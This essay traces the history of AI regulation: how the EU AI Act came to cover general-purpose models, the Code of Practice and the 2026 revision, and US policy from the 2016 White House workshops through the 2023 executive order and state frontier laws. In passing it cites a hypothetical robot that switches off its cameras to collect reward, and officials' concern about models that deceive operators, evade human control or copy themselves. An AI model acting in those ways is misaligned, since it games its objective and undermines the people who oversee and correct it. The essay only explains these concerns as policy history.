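The French government drafted the first duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022, before the French AI company Mistral existed. Eighteen months later, with Mistral to protect, it tried to remove such duties from the law. Advocates who win a clause have to keep defending it, because a government's support can disappear when its interests change.

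Spain, which chaired the Council by then, looked for a compromise. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support its approach when ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and others campaigned publicly to keep foundation models in the law. Their effect is hard to measure, and Parliament's leverage may have mattered more, because its members faced an election in June 2024 and a failure to agree could have put the whole law at risk. Gstrein and colleagues date the political deal to 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, while the Council's timeline gives 9 December.

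### The two levels of duty

The final law dropped the term "foundation model" and returned to "general-purpose AI". It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Gstrein and colleagues note that FLI, in a paper for the trilogues, had recommended that the law's category of general-purpose AI include foundation models and generative systems. The final wording matches that recommendation, though others may also have supported it.

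Every maker of a general-purpose model has a basic set of duties. It must write technical documentation, give companies building on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A maker whose model poses "systemic risk" must also:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
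- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model against theft and other security threats.

The law presumes that a model belongs to the second level if its maker used more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number) for each word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion words or pieces of words would need about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold, and doubling the text would put it over.

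Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the amount without first agreeing on what counts as dangerous. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the second level, which the company can contest. The Commission can also add models trained with less computation or change the threshold. When the negotiators chose the threshold, GPT-4 probably exceeded it, and few if any other models did.

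Companies won concessions on audits and openly published models. The independent audits under discussion in October became evaluations that makers can carry out themselves. This was close to what Microsoft had requested in September, when it proposed removing references to independent experts. The US government had also suggested weaker wording on those experts' independence. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating text from the last days of the talks, includes an exemption for openly published models. In the final law, the exemption spares their makers the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

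The successive texts treat the makers of general-purpose AI very differently.

| Text | Duties for makers | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, November 2021 | None | The whole category is exempt |
| France, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, if a high-risk use is possible | Forbid such uses, or be a small or medium-sized firm |
| Council, November 2022 | All high-risk requirements, once the Commission has adapted them | Forbid such uses |
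| Parliament, June 2023 | Deal with the foreseeable risks of foundation models | Make a system that isn't a foundation model |
| Final law, 2024 | Documentation for all; testing and risk reduction for the most capable | Publish the model openly, if it poses no systemic risk |

Of the texts that gave makers any duties, only those in the second and third rows were not influenced by ChatGPT. If OpenAI had released it a year later, the law would probably have looked like the Council's version, perhaps with some improvements from Parliament. The safety community would have had general-purpose AI in the law, but no compute threshold and no duty to test models for dangerous abilities. But the 2023 negotiators did not have to begin by arguing about whether the law should cover such systems, which probably saved time they turned out to need.

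### The Code of Practice

The law describes the duties only briefly, so the Commission asked outside experts to write a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. Companies that sign the voluntary Code can use it to show that they comply, and those that don't must show it another way.

Industry used the Code to continue the same negotiation. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta's top lobbyist announced in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. The third draft missed its due date of 17 February. Risto Uuk, FLI's head of EU policy and research, blamed industry pressure, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*. He thought the rules on systemic risk were particularly contentious and expected them to cover 10 to 15 of the biggest models. Meyer (2025)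 reported in Fortune that in March some of the lawmakers who had shaped the Act worried that the EU would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. So at least one company found other parts of the Code harder to accept than the part closest to the safety community's concerns.

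FLI was still following these negotiations closely four years after it first commented on the draft Act. A small organisation can easily miss this stage because drafting a code gets much less attention than passing a law, even though much of what a company has to do in practice depends on the code.

### Which part has held up better?

The rules for general-purpose models, which were added after the 2021 draft and finished by negotiators in December 2023, took effect on schedule in August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules for high-risk systems, the core of the draft, were due to take effect that same month, but the EU postponed them in June 2026.

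The revision partly concerned general-purpose AI. In an April negotiating paper, the Council of the EU (2026) listed five topics on which it wanted room to compromise. One was how to divide powers between national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, when the same company makes both a model and the product built on it. An earlier draft had limited that office's powers, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. None of the five topics concerned the duties of model makers.

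The comparison is not quite fair to the 2021 rules, which apply to a very large number of companies, including hospitals' suppliers and small software firms. Many of those companies were waiting for technical standards that were not ready. The systemic-risk rules apply to a handful of rich companies that already test their models. They were also much easier to keep on schedule because they mainly require companies to write things down, and the power to fine took effect a year later. With only a few months of enforcement by December 2026, nobody yet knows whether the Commission will punish a large American company for a poor safety evaluation.

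The bans on practices such as social scoring, another early part of the law, have lasted very well. They go back to the "red lines" of the 2019 expert group and took effect in February 2025. In the 2026 revision, governments were negotiating about adding new prohibitions. A short ban on a specific practice needs no technical standards and costs most companies nothing, and that seems to have mattered more than when lawmakers wrote it.

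Brown predicted in 2020 that governments would return to a subject only once every five or ten years. The EU approved its revision of the AI Act less than two years after the Act entered into force. This counts against the prediction, but the pressure to reopen the law came largely from people who wanted lighter rules for European business. Anyone in the safety community who hoped to use the revision to strengthen the duties on frontier models would have had to do so in a negotiation that others had started for the opposite reason.

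## Who set the terms in Washington from 2016 to 2022, and where were safety researchers?

Safety researchers were in Washington from the start. In 2016 the White House asked the public how to keep AI safe and under control, and the main safety organisations answered. Two of them advised against regulation. Over the next six years, civil-rights advocates and scholars of algorithmic bias shaped the White House's best-known AI document, while a few people with ties to the safety community took jobs in national security.

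Congress passed no broad law on AI in this period. The National AI Initiative Act of January 2021 coordinated federal research and did not regulate companies. For the US at least, this weakens the premise that governments were going to make rules regardless of what safety researchers did. The terms others could set in Washington were mostly guidance, research priorities and export rules, which a later president could change without Congress.

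### The White House asks about safety

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five public workshops on AI between 24 May and 7 July 2016. They covered law, social good, the future of the field, safety and control, and economic effects. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), more than 2,000 people attended in person, and a written request for information drew 161 responses.

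Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, spoke at the safety workshop in Pittsburgh. He was first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that June, which uses a cleaning robot to show how a system can go wrong. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its own cameras. The council reproduced the paper's list of five such problems in its final report that October, only four months after the paper was published.

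Speakers at the other workshops were less receptive. The Future of Life Institute reported that many at the first two, especially the one on law, wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of AGI. Still, the White House had asked for written comments on topics including "the safety and control issues for AI". Moës thought in 2020 that it was too early to raise AGI in Brussels, but in 2016 officials in Washington had more or less invited people to raise it.

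### What the safety organisations asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the responses in September 2016. Nick Bostrom wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that regulating AI because of long-term concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable", since existing systems were far from powerful enough to threaten society and might not be for decades. He asked the government to fund technical safety research and to consult groups that study the future risks of AI.

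The institute had access to governments. It had already advised the UK prime minister's office, the foreign ministries of Finland, Japan and Singapore, and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its research proposals were specific. One was to find ways to supervise a system when people can check only a little of its work, and another was to ensure that a system has no incentive to resist being switched off. The submission also named six researchers whom officials could call, but it had no comparable list of policies.

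MIRI recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were very uncertain about AI's future and because the technology could save many lives in the near future. It also warned that engineers who fear losing a race will cut corners on safety, and suggested that governments use incentives to get companies and countries to work together.

FLI made the most measurable request, that at least 5% of AI research funding go to safety, robustness and related work. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so 5% of that would have been about $55 million a year. FLI also wanted the US to support an international agreement to keep humans in control of weapons. None of the three organisations asked for licences, compulsory tests or a duty to tell the government about powerful systems.

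Many of the other respondents also opposed broad rules, though for different reasons.

| Respondent in 2016 | On rules | On long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Far too early to regulate over long-term concerns | Serious; fund research now |
| MIRI | Against broad regulation | Serious; fund research and discourage races |
| FLI | An international agreement on autonomous weapons | Serious; at least 5% of funding for safety |
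| US Chamber of Commerce | Existing laws cover AI well | Fears of rogue AI misunderstand the technology |
| Google | Cautious, with expert agencies in the lead | Discussion remains speculative |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers | Step by step, with no blanket law | Most researchers doubt superintelligence, but safety engineering needs money |
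| Center for Data Innovation, a think tank | Against compulsory transparency | The government should dispel the "myths" |

The council concluded that commenters generally thought broad regulation would be inadvisable for the time being. The safety organisations were part of that consensus. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that wanted light regulation, supported its case by quoting FLI's argument that the best way to win the race between powerful technology and human wisdom was to speed up wisdom rather than impede the technology.

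If the safety organisations had asked for rules, they probably would not have got any, because they sent only a handful of the 161 responses and industry would have objected. But asking would have put on record that the people most worried about AI wanted the government to do something besides pay for research. As it was, officials who read the responses in 2016 could reasonably have concluded that nobody serious wanted AI regulation.

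A few respondents were bolder. Boeing's representative wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", which is harsher than anything in MIRI's submission. Respondent 96 wanted a legal duty to disclose the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems, and suggested enforcing it through research into detecting powerful systems by the energy, chips and network capacity they use. The EU's compute threshold rests on a similar idea, that a powerful model needs an amount of computing that is hard to hide. Respondent 96 had sketched a way to regulate frontier models in two paragraphs, seven years before the EU settled on one, and the larger safety organisations could have developed it.

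Safety researchers had reasons for staying out of early AI policy. Huw Price of Cambridge quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who estimated that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be positive or negative. Staff at Open Philanthropy were still using almost the same phrase about AI policy in 2020.

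### What the White House concluded

In a report published on 12 October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council judged that AGI was at least decades away and very unlikely within 20 years. That forecast runs until 2036, but it already looks much less plausible than it did then.

The council decided that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and pay for longer-term research. This argument was sensible for research, which is useful either way, but weaker for rules, because a law against biased hiring software does nothing about a dangerous model that nobody uses for hiring. However, the safety organisations had not proposed any rule that would have shown this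 difference.

Safety researchers were mostly pleased with the White House OSTP report. MIRI called it "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI "reasonable" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Hibbard was much less happy in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He mocked the report for comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing and suggested that the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He suspected that officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public.

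Of the council's 23 recommendations, those on fairness gave officials more to do than the main one on safety. The council asked federal agencies that used AI for important decisions about individuals to check that it was effective and fair, and asked agencies that paid state and local governments to use such systems to review the terms of their grants. On safety, it asked AI professionals and safety professionals to keep working towards a mature field of safety engineering, but did not ask any agency to act.

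The difference probably had more to do with evidence than with attendance. Fairness was a common theme at three of the five workshops, and speakers could cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that had found signs of racial bias in risk scores some judges used. An official can respond to that by telling an agency to check its sentencing software. Safety researchers' example was a hypothetical robot, and it is much less obvious what an official should tell an agency to do about that.

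The council did recommend watching for AGI. It wanted a subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on AI milestones, and companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one. Researchers had suggested three signs that AGI might be approaching: a single system doing a wider range of loosely defined tasks, one method replacing several specialised ones, and "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it has learned to something new. The council's example of transfer learning was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

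By the end of 2022, chatbots fit all three descriptions well, so the list was useful. The request to companies was an early, voluntary version of the reporting duties that safety advocates later wanted. But the Obama administration had only three months left in office. In an interview that MIRI quoted, President Obama also saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks for general intelligence, but he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats.

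The safety organisations did better with the research plan that accompanied the report. One of its seven strategies was to make AI systems safe and secure, including in the long term. The Trump administration asked for comments on the plan in September and October 2018, according to NITRD (2018), the office that coordinates federal computing research. The June 2019 update kept most of the plan and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with business, according to NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020).

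This fits Moës's prediction that officials copy earlier wording, and here the wording survived a change of party. But it is a fairly easy test of the prediction, because a research priority costs companies nothing and so nobody had much reason to remove it.

Safety researchers took part in the 2016 process when the White House invited them, so the premise that they stayed out is false in that case. They had some influence on the White House's research agenda but none on regulation, because they did not want any.

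### From a summer workshop to a bill of rights

The workshop in New York on 7 July 2016 had a more lasting effect than the others. Its conference, "AI Now", dealt with the social and economic effects of AI "in the near term". The following year its organisers, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, founded the AI Now Institute, which gave ethics and accountability scholars a permanent organisation. The Pittsburgh workshop on safety does not seem to have led to anything similar.

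Five years later, people from this field were writing policy inside the White House. OSTP announced in October 2021 that it would draw up a bill of rights for AI because the country should "clarify the rights and freedoms we expect data-driven technologies to respect" (quoted in EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document*, 2022). Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and deputy director of the office, set out the plan in an op-ed. The team included Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, computer scientists known for their research on algorithmic fairness.

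The result came out on 4 October 2022. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* sets out five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before release, keep monitoring it, and be prepared not to release it.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** They should use representative data and check whether a system treats some groups worse.
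- **Data privacy.** They should collect only the data they need and ask permission where possible.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when a system affects them and why it reached its result.
- **Human alternatives.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach somebody who can fix a mistake.

The office justified these principles with harms that had already happened. Systems meant to help with patient care had proved unsafe or biased, hiring and credit algorithms had reproduced old inequalities, and companies had tracked people without their consent. The office also tied the project to the order on racial equity that President Biden signed on his first day in office. Someone who worked on the document told Tech Policy Press in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that it was meant to go beyond high-level principles and give specific instructions.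 A technical handbook accompanied the text.

The Blueprint applied to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. Even simple tenant-screening software meets this test, while a very capable model still in the laboratory may not, because it has not yet affected anyone's access to resources or services. Neither the principles nor the test refers to AGI or general-purpose models.

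But the Blueprint's first principle is closer to the safety community's concerns than its origins suggest. It calls for testing before release, independent evaluation with public results wherever possible, and attention to unsafe outcomes "beyond the intended use". The EU's 2021 draft, by contrast, tied testing of high-risk systems to their intended purpose. A safety rule for frontier models could have reused much of the Blueprint's wording and changed only the scope.

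Officials consulted widely for a year, holding listening sessions and private meetings, taking comments by email, and running six panel discussions. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Listening to the American People* lists co-hosts including the Center for American Progress, New America and EPIC, none of them part of the safety community. Safety researchers could have emailed comments, and some may have. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and Policy Implications* praised the breadth of the consultation and suggested that future efforts copy it.

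This part of the Washington record best fits the claim that safety researchers were absent. Ethics scholars held the jobs, civil-rights and privacy organisations co-hosted the discussions, and the text reflects their concerns. If safety researchers took part at all, they did so quietly.

That absence had limited consequences, however, because the Blueprint was a set of non-binding guidelines, as the National Law Review noted on its release. It created no new duties for companies, though states began to pass binding rules on bias and automated decisions, which other groups wrote. Friedler presented the Blueprint at Brookings (2022) on 5 December, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The document's focus on people's rights against automated decisions then had to compete with the chatbot for attention.

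### Guidance and standards

In November 2020, the White House budget office issued a memorandum giving agencies their main instructions on regulating private uses of AI. The office told them to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back innovation. The memorandum covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and explicitly excluded general AI. The US Chamber of Commerce had strongly endorsed the draft and would probably have found little to object to in the final version.

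In this case, officials deliberately excluded AGI from the policy. More comments from safety researchers would probably not have changed that, since the Trump administration wanted agencies to regulate less. The safety community's best-known institute had also told the previous administration that such regulation was undesirable, so it is hard to call the exclusion a defeat for that community. The memorandum mainly instructed agencies to be careful about making rules, so it left no detailed scheme for safety advocates to undo later.

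The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice, was more open to outsiders. When it asked for comments on AI standards in May 2019, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, sent a detailed response. The response began with what the centre called the "standard model" of AI, in which a system achieves some objective as well as it can.

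Russell worries that people using this model will leave things out of the objective. MIRI had quoted his explanation to the White House in 2016. He said that if a system's objective mentions only some of the things it can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values when this helps even slightly with the ones mentioned. If a delivery service tells its software to minimise time and fuel but forgets to mention noise, the software may send every lorry past a hospital at three in the morning.

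In the National AI Initiative Act, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST began drafting in 2021 and released the final version in January 2023. The framework is largely about how organisations should run themselves, and advises them to assign responsibility for AI risks, work out where a system will operate, measure its performance and deal with the problems they find. It gives bias, privacy and explanation much more space than anything resembling Russell's argument about objectives.

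In one passage, NIST went much further and advised organisations to safely stop developing and deploying any system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Researchers at Berkeley had urged NIST to address catastrophic risk during the drafting, so the safety community may deserve some credit. But risk managers in other industries also plan for catastrophes, so NIST might have included the passage anyway.

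The advice is voluntary, and the framework does not explain how a developer would know that a risk is catastrophic. Still, an official American document recommended halting the development of dangerous AI two months before FLI's open letter asked for a pause. Safety researchers took part in this standards work and probably had a modest influence. It suited them because NIST wanted technical detail and the work attracted little political attention.

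### The route through national security

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission's main concern was that China might overtake the US. In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged the government to spend far more on AI and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, the kind of agreement FLI had requested in 2016.

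The groups' usual positions were reversed at the NSCAI. Someone with close ties to the safety community had a seat on the commission, while EPIC, a privacy organisation that co-hosted White House discussions on the Blueprint, was outside the process. The NSCAI's paper on the research plan became public because EPIC had sought the commission's records.

Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then run IARPA, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million to spend over several years. CSET gave officials analysis of subjects they already worried about, such as Chinese AI research, the supply of skilled workers and the manufacture of computer chips.

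This was close to Flynn's 2017 recommendation to build expertise and get people into positions of influence before asking for much. The approach did get people into such positions. Matheny joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and Saif Khan, who had studied the chip supply chain at CSET, moved to the National Security Council.

On 7 October 2022, three days after the Blueprint came out, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. These controls were binding and affected the resource that matters most for training frontier models. They probably had a larger direct effect on who could build the most capable systems than anything else the US government did about AI in these six years.

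Open Philanthropy funded CSET, CSET's analysts identified chips as a point where the US had leverage over China, and some of those analysts were in government when it wrote the chip export controls. Crediting or blaming the safety community for the controls requires inferring that these analysts caused them. The national security commission had also recommended restrictions on chipmaking equipment, the Trump administration had already used export rules against the Chinese company Huawei, and both parties were strongly concerned about China. People from CSET may well have made the rules more precise, or brought them forward, without being the reason for them.

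The government's stated reasons were China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. They did not include the safety community's central fear, that anyone, American or Chinese, might lose control of a very capable system. So the community gained influence over chips through its most successful channel, but did not get that fear into the policy.

This may have done harm. In 2016 MIRI and FLI had warned that a race would lead developers to neglect safety, and had wanted governments to encourage cooperation. The reader who criticised Flynn's plan in 2017 had hoped that officials would first hear of AI as a safety problem rather than as a source of military advantage. By 2022 the officials with the most power over AI saw it largely as a contest with China. Chip controls might still reduce the danger if they give the top developers a lead and those developers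 use it to be careful. But the controls might also persuade the US and China that slowing down is too risky.

People linked to the safety community were therefore present in national security policy and quite possibly influential, but they said little about catastrophic risk, so a historian who looked only for their arguments about extinction would miss nearly all of their involvement.

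## What did safety advocates gain and lose in the US after 2022?

Safety advocates gained a binding federal rule on frontier models in October 2023 and lost it less than 15 months later, when the presidency changed hands. They failed to get an ambitious California bill enacted in 2024, then won milder laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress had not passed a general AI law by early December 2026. Industry money influenced several of these fights, but less reliably than one would expect from the amounts spent. The older framing of AI as a civil-rights problem did surprisingly little to block safety rules.

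### Congress wants to learn

In March 2023, FLI published its letter asking for a pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made the worry harder to dismiss as science fiction.

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings Akash had with congressional staff that May and June while working with CAIS. Akash had expected ridicule but found people desperate for someone to explain AI to them. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing a bill or working on someone else's. But Akash counted only about four staff members, three Democrats and one Republican, who both cared a lot about extinction and could do much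 to advance a bill.

Before going to Washington, Akash consulted people working on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and one prominent figure asked Akash not to do so. So the hesitation of 2016 and 2017 lasted into the months when Congress was most curious about AI.

AI companies hesitated less than safety researchers to engage with lawmakers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2023 and met dozens of lawmakers, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Altman wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI. Many safety advocates wanted this too, because officials could stop a dangerous project by refusing it a license. Developers who publish their models openly feared that licensing would shut them out. Congress therefore heard the safety community's most ambitious request partly from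 a company that stood to gain from it.

Congress did hear from safety researchers that autumn. Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation that advises the government, testified to a Senate panel in September about existential risk and biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework for a law, but Congress never passed the law.

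### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden acted without Congress by signing *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October. The order included both rules for frontier models and instructions on civil rights.

The frontier rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's officials gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is the safety community's central fear. The White House had decided in 2016 that this fear should have little effect on policy, but Biden's officials included it in a legal definition.

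Companies building such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and what they found when they tried to make it misbehave. Until the government wrote guidance on testing, the reports had to cover any tests of the model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Under these rules, the department could demand this information but could not use it to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

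Until the department set other conditions, developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's later threshold. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations. GPT-4 probably used far fewer, so officials were aiming at the next generation of models. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

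Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26-operation threshold for models in about 12 days, though real clusters run well below their maximum. The reporting requirement resembles what Respondent 96 suggested to the White House in 2016.

The civil-rights provisions built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Biden cited along with the NIST framework. Biden gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. The labour secretary had to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring with AI, and the housing department had to publish guidance on its use in tenant screening. The health department had to plan how people could find out that an algorithm was involved in a decision about their benefits and appeal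 to a human.

Nearly all of these instructions were for officials, and independent regulators received only encouragement. The safety provisions required private companies to report to the government, while the civil-rights provisions gave them no comparable new duty. This comparison slightly overstates the safety side's gains, because landlords and employers already had to obey laws against discrimination, and guidance could make those laws more effective. No existing law covered a model that deceives its operators. Still, ethics scholars had been in the White House first, and their framing didn't prevent a safety rule a year after the Blueprint.

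Safety-minded people had probably helped. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Jason Matheny, who had left the White House to run RAND, told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action due the following week. Matheny had good reason to overstate RAND's influence to his staff, but he had recently worked in the White House, where Alstott had been a colleague. If his claim is right, the safety community won its only binding federal rule on frontier models much as Flynn had recommended in 2017, by getting people into government before asking for policies.

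### Fellows in Congress

Seventeen days before Biden signed the order, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the same strategy as a scandal. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. The three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI each had a Horizon fellow, as did Blumenthal.

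One of the critics' two complaints was about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main donor had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders had policy interests. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme served no particular policy goal and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy had offered in an August 2022 document to consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued a range of opinions.

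The other complaint was that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the Blueprint, feared that Congress would give AI "one shot" and then lose interest. The executive order is some evidence against this fear, since Biden used it to act on both sets of concerns, but adding a section to an order is much easier than finding time in the Senate for another bill.

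Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also argued that licensing would entrench the biggest companies because few others could comply. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for frontier models impose costs only on rich companies. His point holds well for the reporting rule, since no small firm could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Raji's argument is stronger on licensing, which would add a legal barrier for any newcomer trying to catch up.

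The story did not stop the order, but it spread. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, said that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly". Paying for congressional fellows is legal and common, including in technology policy. The safety community was more vulnerable to the charge because it had worked quietly, so few people in Washington knew who its members were or what they wanted.

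### Industry catches up

Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 1,552 cases of a client hiring a lobbyist to work on AI in 2022, and 3,410 in 2023. Some lobbyists worked for several clients, so the 2023 figure represents 2,136 people. Much of their work was teaching. Craig Albright, a lobbyist for a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that "we are pushing on an open door". Akash had also found Congress receptive a year or so earlier, but industry could send far more people.

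By spring 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign to persuade lawmakers that strict safety rules would hand America's lead in AI to China. Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch supported the campaign. Some lawmakers had changed their minds. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023, told Politico that being scared was not enough and that legislation needed a specific harm to prevent. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, chair of the House task force on AI, called licensing the wrong path.

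Access certainly helped, but money alone does not explain this. Lieu's objection was reasonable, and safety advocates needed to answer it. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that safety advocates had left some officials with a more urgent sense of biological risk than the evidence then justified, and lost credibility when studies found that existing models gave limited help. The China argument also worked partly because officials already saw AI as a contest.

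### California's veto

The fullest test of a safety bill was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and CAIS's political arm co-sponsored. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the law and caused serious harm.

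Opponents of SB 1047 included technology investors, Meta, OpenAI and academics who work with open models. Leicht notes that they mostly kept opposing it even after Wiener made large concessions. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* takes this as a sign that Democrats would have blocked a national law too. The Hollywood actors' union endorsed the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, the union's letter made it sound mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs.

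California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. His objection reflected the older approach of regulating AI by its use, which the EU had chosen in its 2021 draft. If his stated reason was his real one, the veto is the clearest American case of an earlier approach to AI regulation defeating a safety bill.

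I doubt the framing decided the veto, though, because exactly a year later Newsom himself signed a law, Wiener's SB 53, that also singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The two bills differed more in what they required of developers, as SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duty to take reasonable care. Those were among the parts companies had fought hardest, so their opposition explains the veto better than Newsom's stated reason does.

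### The laws that passed

Three states have now passed laws for frontier developers. The table sets them beside the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| Bill | Status | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit, reasonable care, incident reports within 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
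| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audit in July 2026 as the first that any state had required of large frontier developers.

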